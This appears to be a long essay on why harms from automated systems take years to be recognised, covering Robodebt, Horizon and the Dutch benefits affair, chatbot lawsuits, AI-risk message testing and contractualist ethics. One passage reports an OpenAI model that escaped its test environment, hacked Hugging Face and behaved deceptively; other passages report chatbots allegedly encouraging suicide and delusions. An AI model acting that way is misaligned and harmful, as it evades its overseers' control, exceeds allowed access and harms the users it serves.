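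Fujitsu supplied the Horizon software that kept the accounts of post office branches. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing. The government-owned Post Office required the self-employed subpostmasters who ran the branches to cover the apparent shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports around 1,000 wrongful convictions from 1999 to 2015. Thousands of other subpostmasters paid for shortfalls that did not exist. Some victims went to prison, and others lost their businesses or homes.

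Computers played a smaller part in the Dutch affair. From 2013, software helped the tax office choose which benefit claims to check, and it gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. But officials made the decisions, and they read the law so harshly that a parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay everything. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), penalties raised one couple's bill from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care.

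One article says courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while another puts the number at more than 1,600. Neither number shows how many of the children would have stayed at home without the scandal, since some families may have had other serious problems.

### How long recognition took

In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date, because someone may have complained or appeared in the press earlier. The delays are in years and are approximate.

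| | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | Horizon | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | July 2015 | 2004 | 1999 | October 2013 |
| First complaints | By 2016 | By 2014 | 2000 | By 2015 |
| Victims named in national media or a lawsuit | By February 2017 | By late 2019 | May 2009 | 2015 |
| First major court ruling against the state | November 2019 | October 2019 | March 2019 | July 2022 |
| Official admission | November 2019 | June 2019 | December 2019 | December 2016 |
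| First broad compensation | 2022 | 2021 | 2020 | 2024 |
| **Harm to admission** | 4 | 15 | 20 | 3 |
| **Complaint to admission** | At least 3 | At least 5 | 19 | At least 1 |
| **Naming to admission** | At least 3 | Unclear | 11 | 1 |
| **Harm to compensation** | 7 | 17 | 21 | 10 |

Publicly identifying victims is not enough to bring a quick response. Rhys Cauzzo, a 28-year-old Australian, died by suicide in January 2017 while debt collectors were pursuing him. His mother, Jenny Miller, told his story to a national newspaper the next month, but the government kept Robodebt running for almost three more years. In Britain, the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the accounts of seven subpostmasters in 2009, but the Post Office went on prosecuting others. Local newspapers had already spent years naming subpostmasters as thieves.

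Michigan admitted its errors soonest but then resisted paying damages. Three men sued in 2015, and the legal fight lasted seven years, according to Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* (2022). In 2019, the state supreme court let the case continue but reduced the number of people who could claim. It did not rule until 2022 that the state could owe them money.

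### Why identifiable people stayed invisible

Most victims did not know that there were others. Horizon helpline staff often told subpostmasters who called that nobody else was having trouble. There is less evidence that officials said this in the other three cases, but they dealt with each person separately, which had much the same effect. An Australian victim quoted in *Robodebt*, by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022), described the experience as "you, as an individual, fighting the Commonwealth of Australia".

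A person facing an official letter alone also has to overcome the suspicion that the letter is right. All four systems made the accused prove their innocence. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, which subpostmasters could rarely supply. In the Netherlands, the National Ombudsman told a parliamentary inquiry that the government called any misstep fraud, even a misunderstanding, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). Australia's social services minister had promised to be a "welfare cop". People who complained in public therefore risked being seen as cheats who had been caught.

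Complaining in public could also bring government retaliation, which experiments on identified victims do not include. After the Australian writer Andie Fox published a newspaper column in 2017 criticizing her treatment, the government gave details of her case to another journalist. The Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the minister then in charge, Alan Tudge, had used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which it called an abuse of power.

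The institutions that accused people usually held the best evidence. Subpostmasters could not inspect the underlying Horizon data, and the Post Office long denied that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Under Robodebt, the Australian government asked people to document earnings from as far back as 2010. Some Dutch parents who requested their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

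Even victims who won often helped nobody else. In 2003 a court-appointed expert criticized Horizon in a dispute with one subpostmaster, Julie Wolstenholme, and the Post Office then settled her case confidentially. Confidential settlements were mainly a feature of Horizon, but successful challenges in Australia also stayed out of public view. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging from 2017 onward, but it did not publish its first-level decisions on social security. An appeal by the government would have led to a public ruling. Instead, the government canceled the debt in each case and kept sending the same letters to everyone else.

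Nobody was counting these defeats or any other errors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials track significant tribunal decisions, that the tribunal's successor publish them, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Such an audit could be small. If 93% of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong, a random sample of ten would have contained about nine errors on average.

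Missing information was only part of the problem, though. In 2014, before Robodebt began, government lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, Wilkie (2023), an independent member of parliament, recalls taking constituents' complaints to ministers and the Ombudsman in 2016. The Ombudsman investigated, and in April 2017 reported that the scheme was operating lawfully. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation.

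Dutch institutions failed in a similar way. Dutch News' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reported from the first parliamentary inquiry that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had a role. For years the country's highest administrative court had accepted the rule that one mistake could cost a parent the whole benefit. Thousands of identifiable people could complain through the proper channels without success, because the people handling their complaints shared the tax office's view of the law.

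Beach adds an explanation based on incentives. Ministers and departments could take great risks with an automated process, but other people bore the consequences if it failed. On this view, better records would help only if somebody with power had a reason to read them.

### Harms without a list of victims

Nearly all the victims of these scandals were in the agency's own files, like the customers in the earlier billing-error example, but there is no list of the people air pollution has killed.

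Some harms from automated systems resemble pollution, in that it is hard to identify everyone affected. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes an American unemployment program that began verifying applicants with face recognition. The software failed to recognize a man named Bill Baine, who went without benefits for months. The number of recipients fell by 40% in three weeks, but some who disappeared were presumably fraudsters, and it is unclear how many needed the money. The paper also points to wider harms, such as declining trust in public services, though nobody could list the people who lost trust in the government because of one system.

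The two kinds of harm can also occur together. The Australian government knew who had received a Robodebt demand but not which deaths the demands had caused. The Royal Commission knew of two young men whose debts had contributed to their suicides and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports. In Britain, the Horizon inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what the Post Office did to them. The authorities have a file on each of these people, but may never know for certain whether the systems caused some of the deaths.

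### What ended the delay

In all four countries, recognition came sooner once victims could show a pattern. A subpostmaster whose accounts were £20,000 short might be a thief, but it is much harder to believe that hundreds of people with clean records started stealing after the same software arrived. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in 2003, helped bring other subpostmasters together in 2009, after Computer Weekly's article. In the Netherlands, the lawyer Eva González Pérez represented parents who used the same childcare agency, and she could see that the tax office had stopped their benefits as a group. Australians collected their stories on a website called Not My Debt.

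Journalists made these patterns public and kept asking for documents. In the Netherlands, reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL did much of this work, together with a few members of parliament. The reporting led to the June 2019 admission, months before the courts changed their position.

Test cases mattered most in Australia. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government recalculated it as zero, leaving the judges with little to decide. Her lawyers had a second client, Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. By September the Solicitor-General had advised the government that averaging did not comply with the law, and in November the government conceded Amato's case. The two cases were useful because the women had standing and a ruling on their debts would apply to hundreds of thousands of others, although neither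 woman had suffered an unusually severe loss.

Miller and another bereaved mother, Kath Madgwick, gave evidence to the Royal Commission long after averaging had stopped, so their evidence may have influenced what came later but cannot have ended Robodebt. The Commission's work also revealed thousands of documents about what officials had known, which gave lawyers grounds to reopen a 2021 settlement. The new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The judge thanked Miller and Madgwick by name when approving it, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

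### Whether a television drama changed British law

The British network ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* over four nights from January 1, 2024. On January 10 the prime minister announced a law to overturn the Horizon convictions all at once, and Parliament passed it in May. People often cite this as proof that a story can get a government to act when years of evidence have failed to.

Evidence had already led to court rulings, a public inquiry and offers of compensation before the drama was broadcast. Bates and 554 other claimants won two major High Court judgments in 2019, the second of which found that Horizon had been unreliable. The public inquiry began in September 2020, according to the Post Office's *Horizon & Inquiry*. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions on one day in April 2021. In September 2023 the government offered £600,000 to anyone whose conviction a court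 had overturned. In December 2023, about two weeks before the broadcast, its advisory board on Horizon compensation recommended overturning all the convictions. The drama therefore neither exposed the scandal nor gave ministers the idea for the law.

But it probably explains why ministers acted in days. Courts had overturned only 93 convictions in about three years. At that rate, the other 900 or so would have taken almost 30 years, although ministers would surely have tried something faster before then. Many victims had never appealed, some because they no longer trusted any court. Overturning convictions by legislation was also a serious constitutional step, because Parliament would be overruling judges and probably clearing a few guilty people. Public anger made that step much easier to accept.

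The claim that the drama caused the law is therefore partly right. The drama brought the law forward and may have made such a sweeping one possible, but only because the litigation had already established that the victims were innocent. If the drama had aired in 2009, ministers could have replied that the courts had convicted these people.

Its effect on compensation was weaker. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, recalls the public fervor of January 2024 but argues that victims still face a slow and adversarial claims process.

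### Compensation and findings by late 2026

Australia's new settlement, approved on June 23, 2026, provides $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. Most can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which takes longer but could bring much more. People who received a notice but whose debt never depended on averaging get nothing. The judgment projects fixed payments by February 2027 and the rest by July 2028, although a news report in September said the money would arrive by the end of 2026. Parliament has since protected the payments from tax and income tests. The company that helped fund the lawsuit is appealing over its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

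The Anti-Corruption Commission found in March that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions they had made during its investigation would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

In Britain, compensation schemes had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people when the Post Office's chair, Railton, announced in *We apologise unreservedly* that the largest scheme would stop accepting new claims on January 31, 2026. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee urged ministers to clear that scheme's remaining claims by the end of the year and asked Fujitsu for an immediate contribution, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026). Police are waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending charges. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office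 Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said the report would appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and probably later.

Michigan took the least time to finish paying after its settlement, but it paid the fewest people. About 3,000 people shared $20 million, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). That averages less than $7,000 each before legal fees. The state had returned money to many others in 2017, but the 2019 ruling on deadlines kept most of them from seeking damages.

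The Dutch government may also have compensated too many people as victims. It decided to pay €30,000 quickly to each parent it recognized as a victim, without first calculating their losses. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reports, citing insiders and internal documents, that at least 20,000 recipients were not victims. If that is right, the ministry has overpaid by at least €600 million. Poor records had at first hidden the victims and later made it hard to tell who they were. Checking each claim thoroughly would have reduced wrong payments, but it would have made people the state had falsely accused prove their innocence again.

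### Scandals that never surfaced

These four cases are famous because somebody exposed them, which limits what a comparison can show. Victims organized and journalists investigated in all four, but the same may have happened in other cases where the victims were never recognized. The delays in the table may also be shorter than usual, since cases that take fifty years to expose cannot be in it yet. To find out what speeds recognition, researchers would need a list of systems that made false accusations, including those whose victims never got attention, and random audits could produce such a list.

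A second British case suggests that some scandals of this kind have gone unnoticed. Before Horizon, some post offices used a program called Capture, which also seems to have produced false shortfalls in the 1990s. Hardly anyone outside the affected families knew about it until former subpostmasters came forward after watching the 2024 television drama about Horizon, and by then some of those affected had died.

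## AI harms with named victims: lawsuits, hearings and message tests

The victims of Robodebt and Horizon waited years for politicians to believe them, but parents who blame AI chatbots for their children's deaths testified to the US Senate within a year of the first lawsuit. Some campaigners who worry about AI in general, including dangers that have not yet killed anyone, hope to use such cases to win broader rules. Others have had success with legislators by warning them about human extinction.

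### From two lawsuits to a Senate hearing

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people create and talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that fall. She alleged that its chatbots had groomed him sexually and posed as therapists, and that the company had no way to alert an adult when he mentioned suicide. Her lawyer, Meetali Jain, filed the first wrongful death cases against makers of generative AI, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that its chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged him toward suicide for months.

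Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified on September 16, 2025, before a subcommittee led by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. A third parent, who testified as Jane Doe, said her son had survived but was living in a treatment center under constant watch. *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’* (Lima-Strong, 2025) gives the transcript.

As in the Horizon cases, the company held much of the evidence. Garcia said that Character.AI was withholding some of her son's last messages as trade secrets. Doe said it had forced her family into private arbitration over a contract that capped its liability at $100.

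Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was sure that testimony changes votes. He recalled that the full committee had voted unanimously to protect children online because families had told their stories, and "what was an issue far away came close to home". He also promoted the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm their products cause.

### More plaintiffs, most of them adults

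In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of harming ChatGPT users. According to the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, four of the seven users had died, and all but one were adults. One survivor, Allan Brooks, is a 48-year-old Canadian who says ChatGPT fed his delusions about a mathematical theory. He once spent 300 hours with it in three weeks, about 14 hours a day.

Character.AI settled with several families in January 2026, including Setzer's, so no jury will decide whether its chatbots caused his death. The broadcaster NPR found that at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots had reached American courts by September, according to OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). One alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, encouraged a 36-year-old man to plan mass violence before he took his own life. Google replied that Gemini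 had referred him to a crisis hotline.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, sued on October 14 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The eight states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI presents it as safe. OpenAI says it has built protections for young users that many competing products lack.

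Chat logs give these plaintiffs a written record of what the product did, which Norma Broin, the flight attendant with lung cancer, never had. But no one can tell from the logs what would have happened without the chatbot. Many people confide in chatbots when they are already in distress, and chatbots may also prevent some suicides. As with pollution, estimating the number of deaths would require comparing people who were exposed with similar people who were not. The lawsuits cannot provide that comparison, and neither can the reports that Jain's organization has received from roughly 250 people about harm they blame on chatbots.

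### What companies and legislators did

The table lists some of the responses, with whatever connects each of them to the families.

| Response | Timing | Whom it protects | Connection to the families |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new safety features for teenagers | September 2025 | Minors | Followed the Raines' lawsuit |
| California's SB 243 | In force January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Cleared the state senate after Garcia sued but before the Raines did |
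| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | Late 2025 | Minors | Came while several families were suing |
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | Passed a Senate committee in April 2026 | Mainly minors | Parents lobbied for it |
| New York's ban on companion chatbots for minors | Passed the legislature in June 2026 | Minors | Timing only |

Some of the responses that followed the September hearing had begun before it. OpenAI announced its features the same week, according to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*, so it must have started work on them earlier, and the Raines' lawsuit is a likelier cause. Months before the hearing, the state senate had passed SB 243 by 28 votes to 4, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human, to have a plan for users in crisis and to block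 sexual content for minors, as Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains.

The evidence is better for the GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced the month after the hearing. It would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. Medill (2026), a news service at Northwestern University, describes the bill as a response to cases like Setzer's. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that parents wrote to committee leaders before the vote and then watched the committee approve the bill. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* credits the families' stories for the 22–0 vote, which Hawley said came despite intense industry lobbying.

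A bill approved unanimously in committee is still far from becoming law. Members of Congress had been promoting bills on children's online safety for years before any of these deaths. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that another Senate committee approved a package in August 2026 that would require AI companies to offer family accounts, but that the House had already passed a weaker version. In September, OPB reported that the country still had no federal law governing AI systems or the companies that develop them.

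States moved faster. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and noted that legislators often tied them to well-known cases of self-harm. By late April, Nebraska had become the fourth state to enact a chatbot law that year, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

Technology companies have had considerable influence on the content of these laws. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died in 2023 after using Character.AI, went to legislators in Colorado to help design a law. Elsewhere, according to OPB, companies influenced the drafting so much that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. Other bills have narrower gaps. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that Hawaii's bill would require companies to make certain disclosures to children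 only if they had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Some safety advocates think this would let a company ignore strong signs that it was talking to a child. A family's story can get a bill introduced, but the family seldom takes part when lobbyists and legislators settle the definitions.

### Choosing among 18 messages

Campaigners have begun testing which AI harms make people want to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition.

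Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health, with existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers also varied the style of the messages and concluded that theme mattered more.

One message on mental health was written as a first-person story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It scored so badly that it pulled down the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about average. We can't infer much from this about testimony like Garcia's, since a single sentence from an unnamed speaker is barely a story. But the result does weaken the conclusion about theme and style, because with only three messages on each theme, one badly chosen sentence can change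 a theme's rank.

Forced choices show which messages people prefer, not how persuasive any of them is. The messages might all have persuaded many people, or hardly anyone. Participants also only said what they would do. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely linked the threat of losing them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The success of messages about children does not show that a campaign needs a named child, because the survey compared message topics and did not compare an identified child with an unidentified one. Focus group participants did repeatedly bring up Setzer and Raine, so they evidently remembered those cases.

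Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Three suicides that news reports linked to chatbots, including Setzer's and Raine's, each brought a jump in searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI regulation" rose in only one of the three cases, staying near zero until the coverage of Raine in August 2025. Raine's parents were suing the maker of the world's most popular chatbot, which may have made regulation a more obvious thing to look up. The researchers warn that searches are volatile and do not necessarily lead to lasting activity.

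The researchers have an interest in the answer. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to build public concern about AI, and a third works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about existential risk to do worse. But they also advise running campaigns on everyday harms, and some of them work on campaigns for a living.

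### Executives' warnings and a real incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing it, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and behaved deceptively. The incident gave campaigners something more concrete to say about loss of control. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the opinion research firm Engagious, describes how Americans reacted to this story. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial up or down as their opinion of it changes. Engagious held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

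The late-July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified and stopped treating future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

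The victim in that story was a company, and no person was harmed. This suggests that people need an example before a danger seems real, but that the example does not need a sympathetic victim. A child's death can also be an example, but only of what chatbots can do to someone who confides in them.

Participants reacted differently to a harm that may already be happening to them. The claim that AI "is making people dumber" did poorly in July because people who used AI did not think it was making them dumber, though they did worry about children's education and development. Diffuse harms are hard to describe to people for this reason, since they can easily attribute a loss to everyone else when it is too small to notice in themselves. Engagious had more success in August with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which listeners can accept without admitting to any decline of their own.

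Small groups like these can show how people understand a message and why they reject it, including reasons a campaigner might never have guessed, such as users exempting themselves. But they cannot show how common a reaction is or how much a message changes opinion. Engagious calls the effect of the Hugging Face story sizable, but its summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. The August script also differed in other ways, such as including an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. A proper test would randomly assign several hundred people to one version or the other.

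In July, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a way to shut them down in a crisis. If that is typical, campaigners may not need to convince people of the worst dangers to win support for rules against those dangers.

### The case for warning about extinction

ControlAI, a British campaign group, talks to legislators directly about the risk of extinction. With a staff of three, it persuaded more than a hundred members of Parliament's two houses, from several parties, to support AI safety measures publicly. Legislators can spend an hour on an unfamiliar argument and question the person making it, unlike survey respondents choosing among four sentences. Their public support, like a committee vote, does not make law.

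In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This is compatible with the low scores for existential risk in the message test, because people can worry about something and still give priority to a problem that seems closer or easier to fix. When the Seismic Foundation asked people which problems were most important, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment.

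Surveys conflict on whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has held steady at around 60%, citing the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries among other evidence. But campaigners cite the same survey as evidence of a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The figures probably come from differently worded questions. More people will usually agree that something worries them than will pick it from a list of worries, so results can differ even when opinion hasn't changed.

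A larger British experiment supports the campaigners who prefer concrete harms, but not their choice of harm. In early 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On a scale where environmental damage scored 100, extinction had the lowest score, 14. Job losses, which had come first in the American test, scored 58. The best example may depend on the country and on which other harms are tested.

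Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about immediate harms and warning about catastrophe. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, then discussing the Hugging Face incident before turning to catastrophe.

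### Whether the laws reach other harms

So far the political response has mostly focused on people like the victims who became well known. The GUARD Act would make chatbots tell users of every age that they are not human, but its ban on AI companions and its criminal penalties would protect only minors. Yet six of the seven users in the November lawsuits were adults, and about 80% of the people who have asked Jain for help are men. Among broader proposals, the AI LEAD Act would let adults sue as well, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center's model law, the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, is meant to protect all users.

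Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules prompted by the suicides will eventually cover other dangers. If a law makes companies test a chatbot before release, submit to independent audits and pay for the harm they cause, regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. The researchers admit that reform could instead stop at age limits and parental controls. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, concedes in Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* that the cases are likely to produce narrower testing than some people want, but he thinks they could break the taboo against regulating AI at all.

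In the states, concern for child safety has hardly begun to spread to broader AI rules. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* finds legislators moving from broad frameworks to targeted rules, such as those on child safety. One Utah bill combined the two approaches by requiring AI developers to disclose their safety plans and how they would protect children. The White House called the bill "unfixable" and tried to kill it, so including children did not prevent opposition to the broader provisions.

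Some critics think even the narrow laws go too far. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that every new technology sets off a reflex to protect children, and that legislators are copying age checks and bans that failed on social media. Ambrose, who works for a technology policy institute, prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. That is a reasonable way to avoid panic over chatbots, but if legislators applied it to AI in general, they could not act on a danger until it had produced victims.

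The attorneys general have gone furthest in connecting the two kinds of harm. Their lawsuits cover AI agents that hacked other companies as well as injuries to children, and Idaho's refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Unlike climate campaigners, a state that sues under its consumer protection laws does not have to find a plaintiff whose injury stands out. The remedy may still be narrow. When nearly every state settled with Meta in August 2026, Meta agreed to safety measures for children on its own platforms, but the rest of the industry did not have to follow.

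A few states have also passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, which has had no victims. California passed SB 53 in the same session as SB 243. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess such risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025, and in 2026 Illinois added a requirement for yearly independent audits. Publicity about the chatbot deaths may have made legislators more willing to regulate AI, but these laws are based on forecasts and expert warnings.

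## Whether an identified person has a stronger moral claim

Laws based on forecasts protect people whom nobody can name, and the money spent on these laws could often help someone already in danger. Some philosophers think the person in danger has the stronger claim, even if helping that person means more people die.

To compare their arguments, suppose that a city can afford only one of two things. It can pay for an operation for Nora, who will certainly die without it and survive with it. Or it can install a water filter that removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death from each of a million other residents. On average, the filter would save ten lives:

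1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

Assume that the residents' risks are independent of one another and that everyone has equally much to lose by dying.

### The complaint of the person facing certain death

Contractualism is the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who developed it, lets people object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally. The residents therefore can't combine their complaints, and the city has to decide which individual has the strongest one.

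Ex ante contractualists measure a person's complaint by the risk they face before the decision, multiplying each possible harm by its probability (Suikkanen, *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, 2019). Nora faces certain death without the operation, so her complaint is 100,000 times as strong as that of a resident who goes without the filter. On this view, the city should save her, even if there were a billion residents and the filter would save 10,000 lives, because no resident would have a stronger complaint than Nora.

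The best-known defense of this view is Frick's (2015) *Contractualism and social risk*. According to Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, the argument begins with two people. If we can either save Ann from certain death or cut Bob's risk of death from 3% to 1%, we should obviously save Ann. If a hundred people were in Bob's position, cutting their risk would save two lives on average, but each of them would still have a complaint only as strong as Bob's.

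Frick argues for discounting improbable harms with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. The first vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralyzed leg. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Rüger illustrates the choice by scoring a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralyzed leg at 8 and death at 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to each child, and the second has an expected value of 9.99. A parent thinking only of one child would pick the second vaccine, so Frick concludes that we can justify choosing it to every child, including the thousand or so who will die.

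### The complaints of people nobody can name yet

Ex post contractualists judge complaints by the harms that later occur. In Nora's city, the chance that nobody dies from the unfiltered water is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance that at least two people die is 99.95%. Each person who dies will lose as much as Nora would. When the strongest complaints on both sides are equal, Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break the tie, so on this view the city should buy the filter. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but now favors the ex ante one.

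Sophia Reibetanz Moreau defended the ex post view with a case that Suikkanen retells. A hundred laborers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, which is certain to injure one of them. You can remove it, but if you do, you will catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. On the ex ante view, each laborer has a 1% chance of a harm ten times as bad as yours, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, and you don't have to remove the mine. Reibetanz Moreau thought this was clearly wrong, because we know that someone will be hurt, and not knowing who is no reason to care less.

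Rüger's own example is harder for Frick to answer. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them behind thick glass and one behind ordinary glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the thick boxes, which would leave 25 people slightly disfigured, or at the ordinary box, which would kill the person inside. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist would protect her. But suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is where. If death scores 0, disfigurement 9.5 and being unharmed 10, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the thick ones. The ex ante view now favors letting the person in the ordinary box die, although the only change is that no one can see who that is.

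Frick objects in turn that the ex post view treats groups and individuals inconsistently. Suppose a girl called Clara is the only child with the virus, takes the risky vaccine and dies. Suikkanen reports Frick's view that she would have no complaint, because the gamble was a good one for her. If a million children take the same gamble, ex post contractualists say that those who die do have a complaint. The only difference is that if those children had not died, someone else probably would have. Frick thinks that giving weight to this difference amounts to combining the complaints of different people, which contractualists are supposed to reject.

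The ex post view is also very restrictive. Almost anything that millions of people do, including flying and vaccinating children, will kill someone. Fried (2012) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles which truly avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

Zameska (2025) tries to justify some priority for identified people on ex post grounds in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. In the paper's example, someone must either fire at a person with a revolver that has one bullet in its six chambers or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the gun certainly exists and is owed a justification, while the box may contain nobody who is owed one.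 This does little to strengthen Nora's claim, because the residents exist too and some of them will almost certainly die. The argument would matter more if the people at risk might never be born.

### Whether there is a fact about who would die

If ten of the residents carry a gene that makes the water deadly to them, a test could identify them. Frick would treat the carriers as identified if testing is simple and cheap, but not if it is extremely expensive. Żuradzki objects that the strength of their claims would then depend on the price of the test. Inventing a cheaper test would strengthen their claims without changing the danger they face, and an official who preferred not to know who they were could keep those claims weak.

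Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, avoids this problem by ignoring what officials know. If a gene already determines who will die, those ten people have complaints as strong as Nora's even if nobody tests them, and the city should buy the filter. But if the deaths depend on chance events that have not happened yet, no resident is already certain to die. Each resident then has only a very weak complaint, so Nora should have the operation.

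The philosopher Caspar Hare also thinks the difference between a settled fate and pure chance matters. In Żuradzki's account of Hare's 2012 argument, if chance decides who would have died without the filter, there may be no fact about whom it saved. In that case, the city would have done something slightly good for each of a million people rather than something very good for ten. Other things being equal, Hare thinks we should concentrate good effects on one person and spread bad effects among many.

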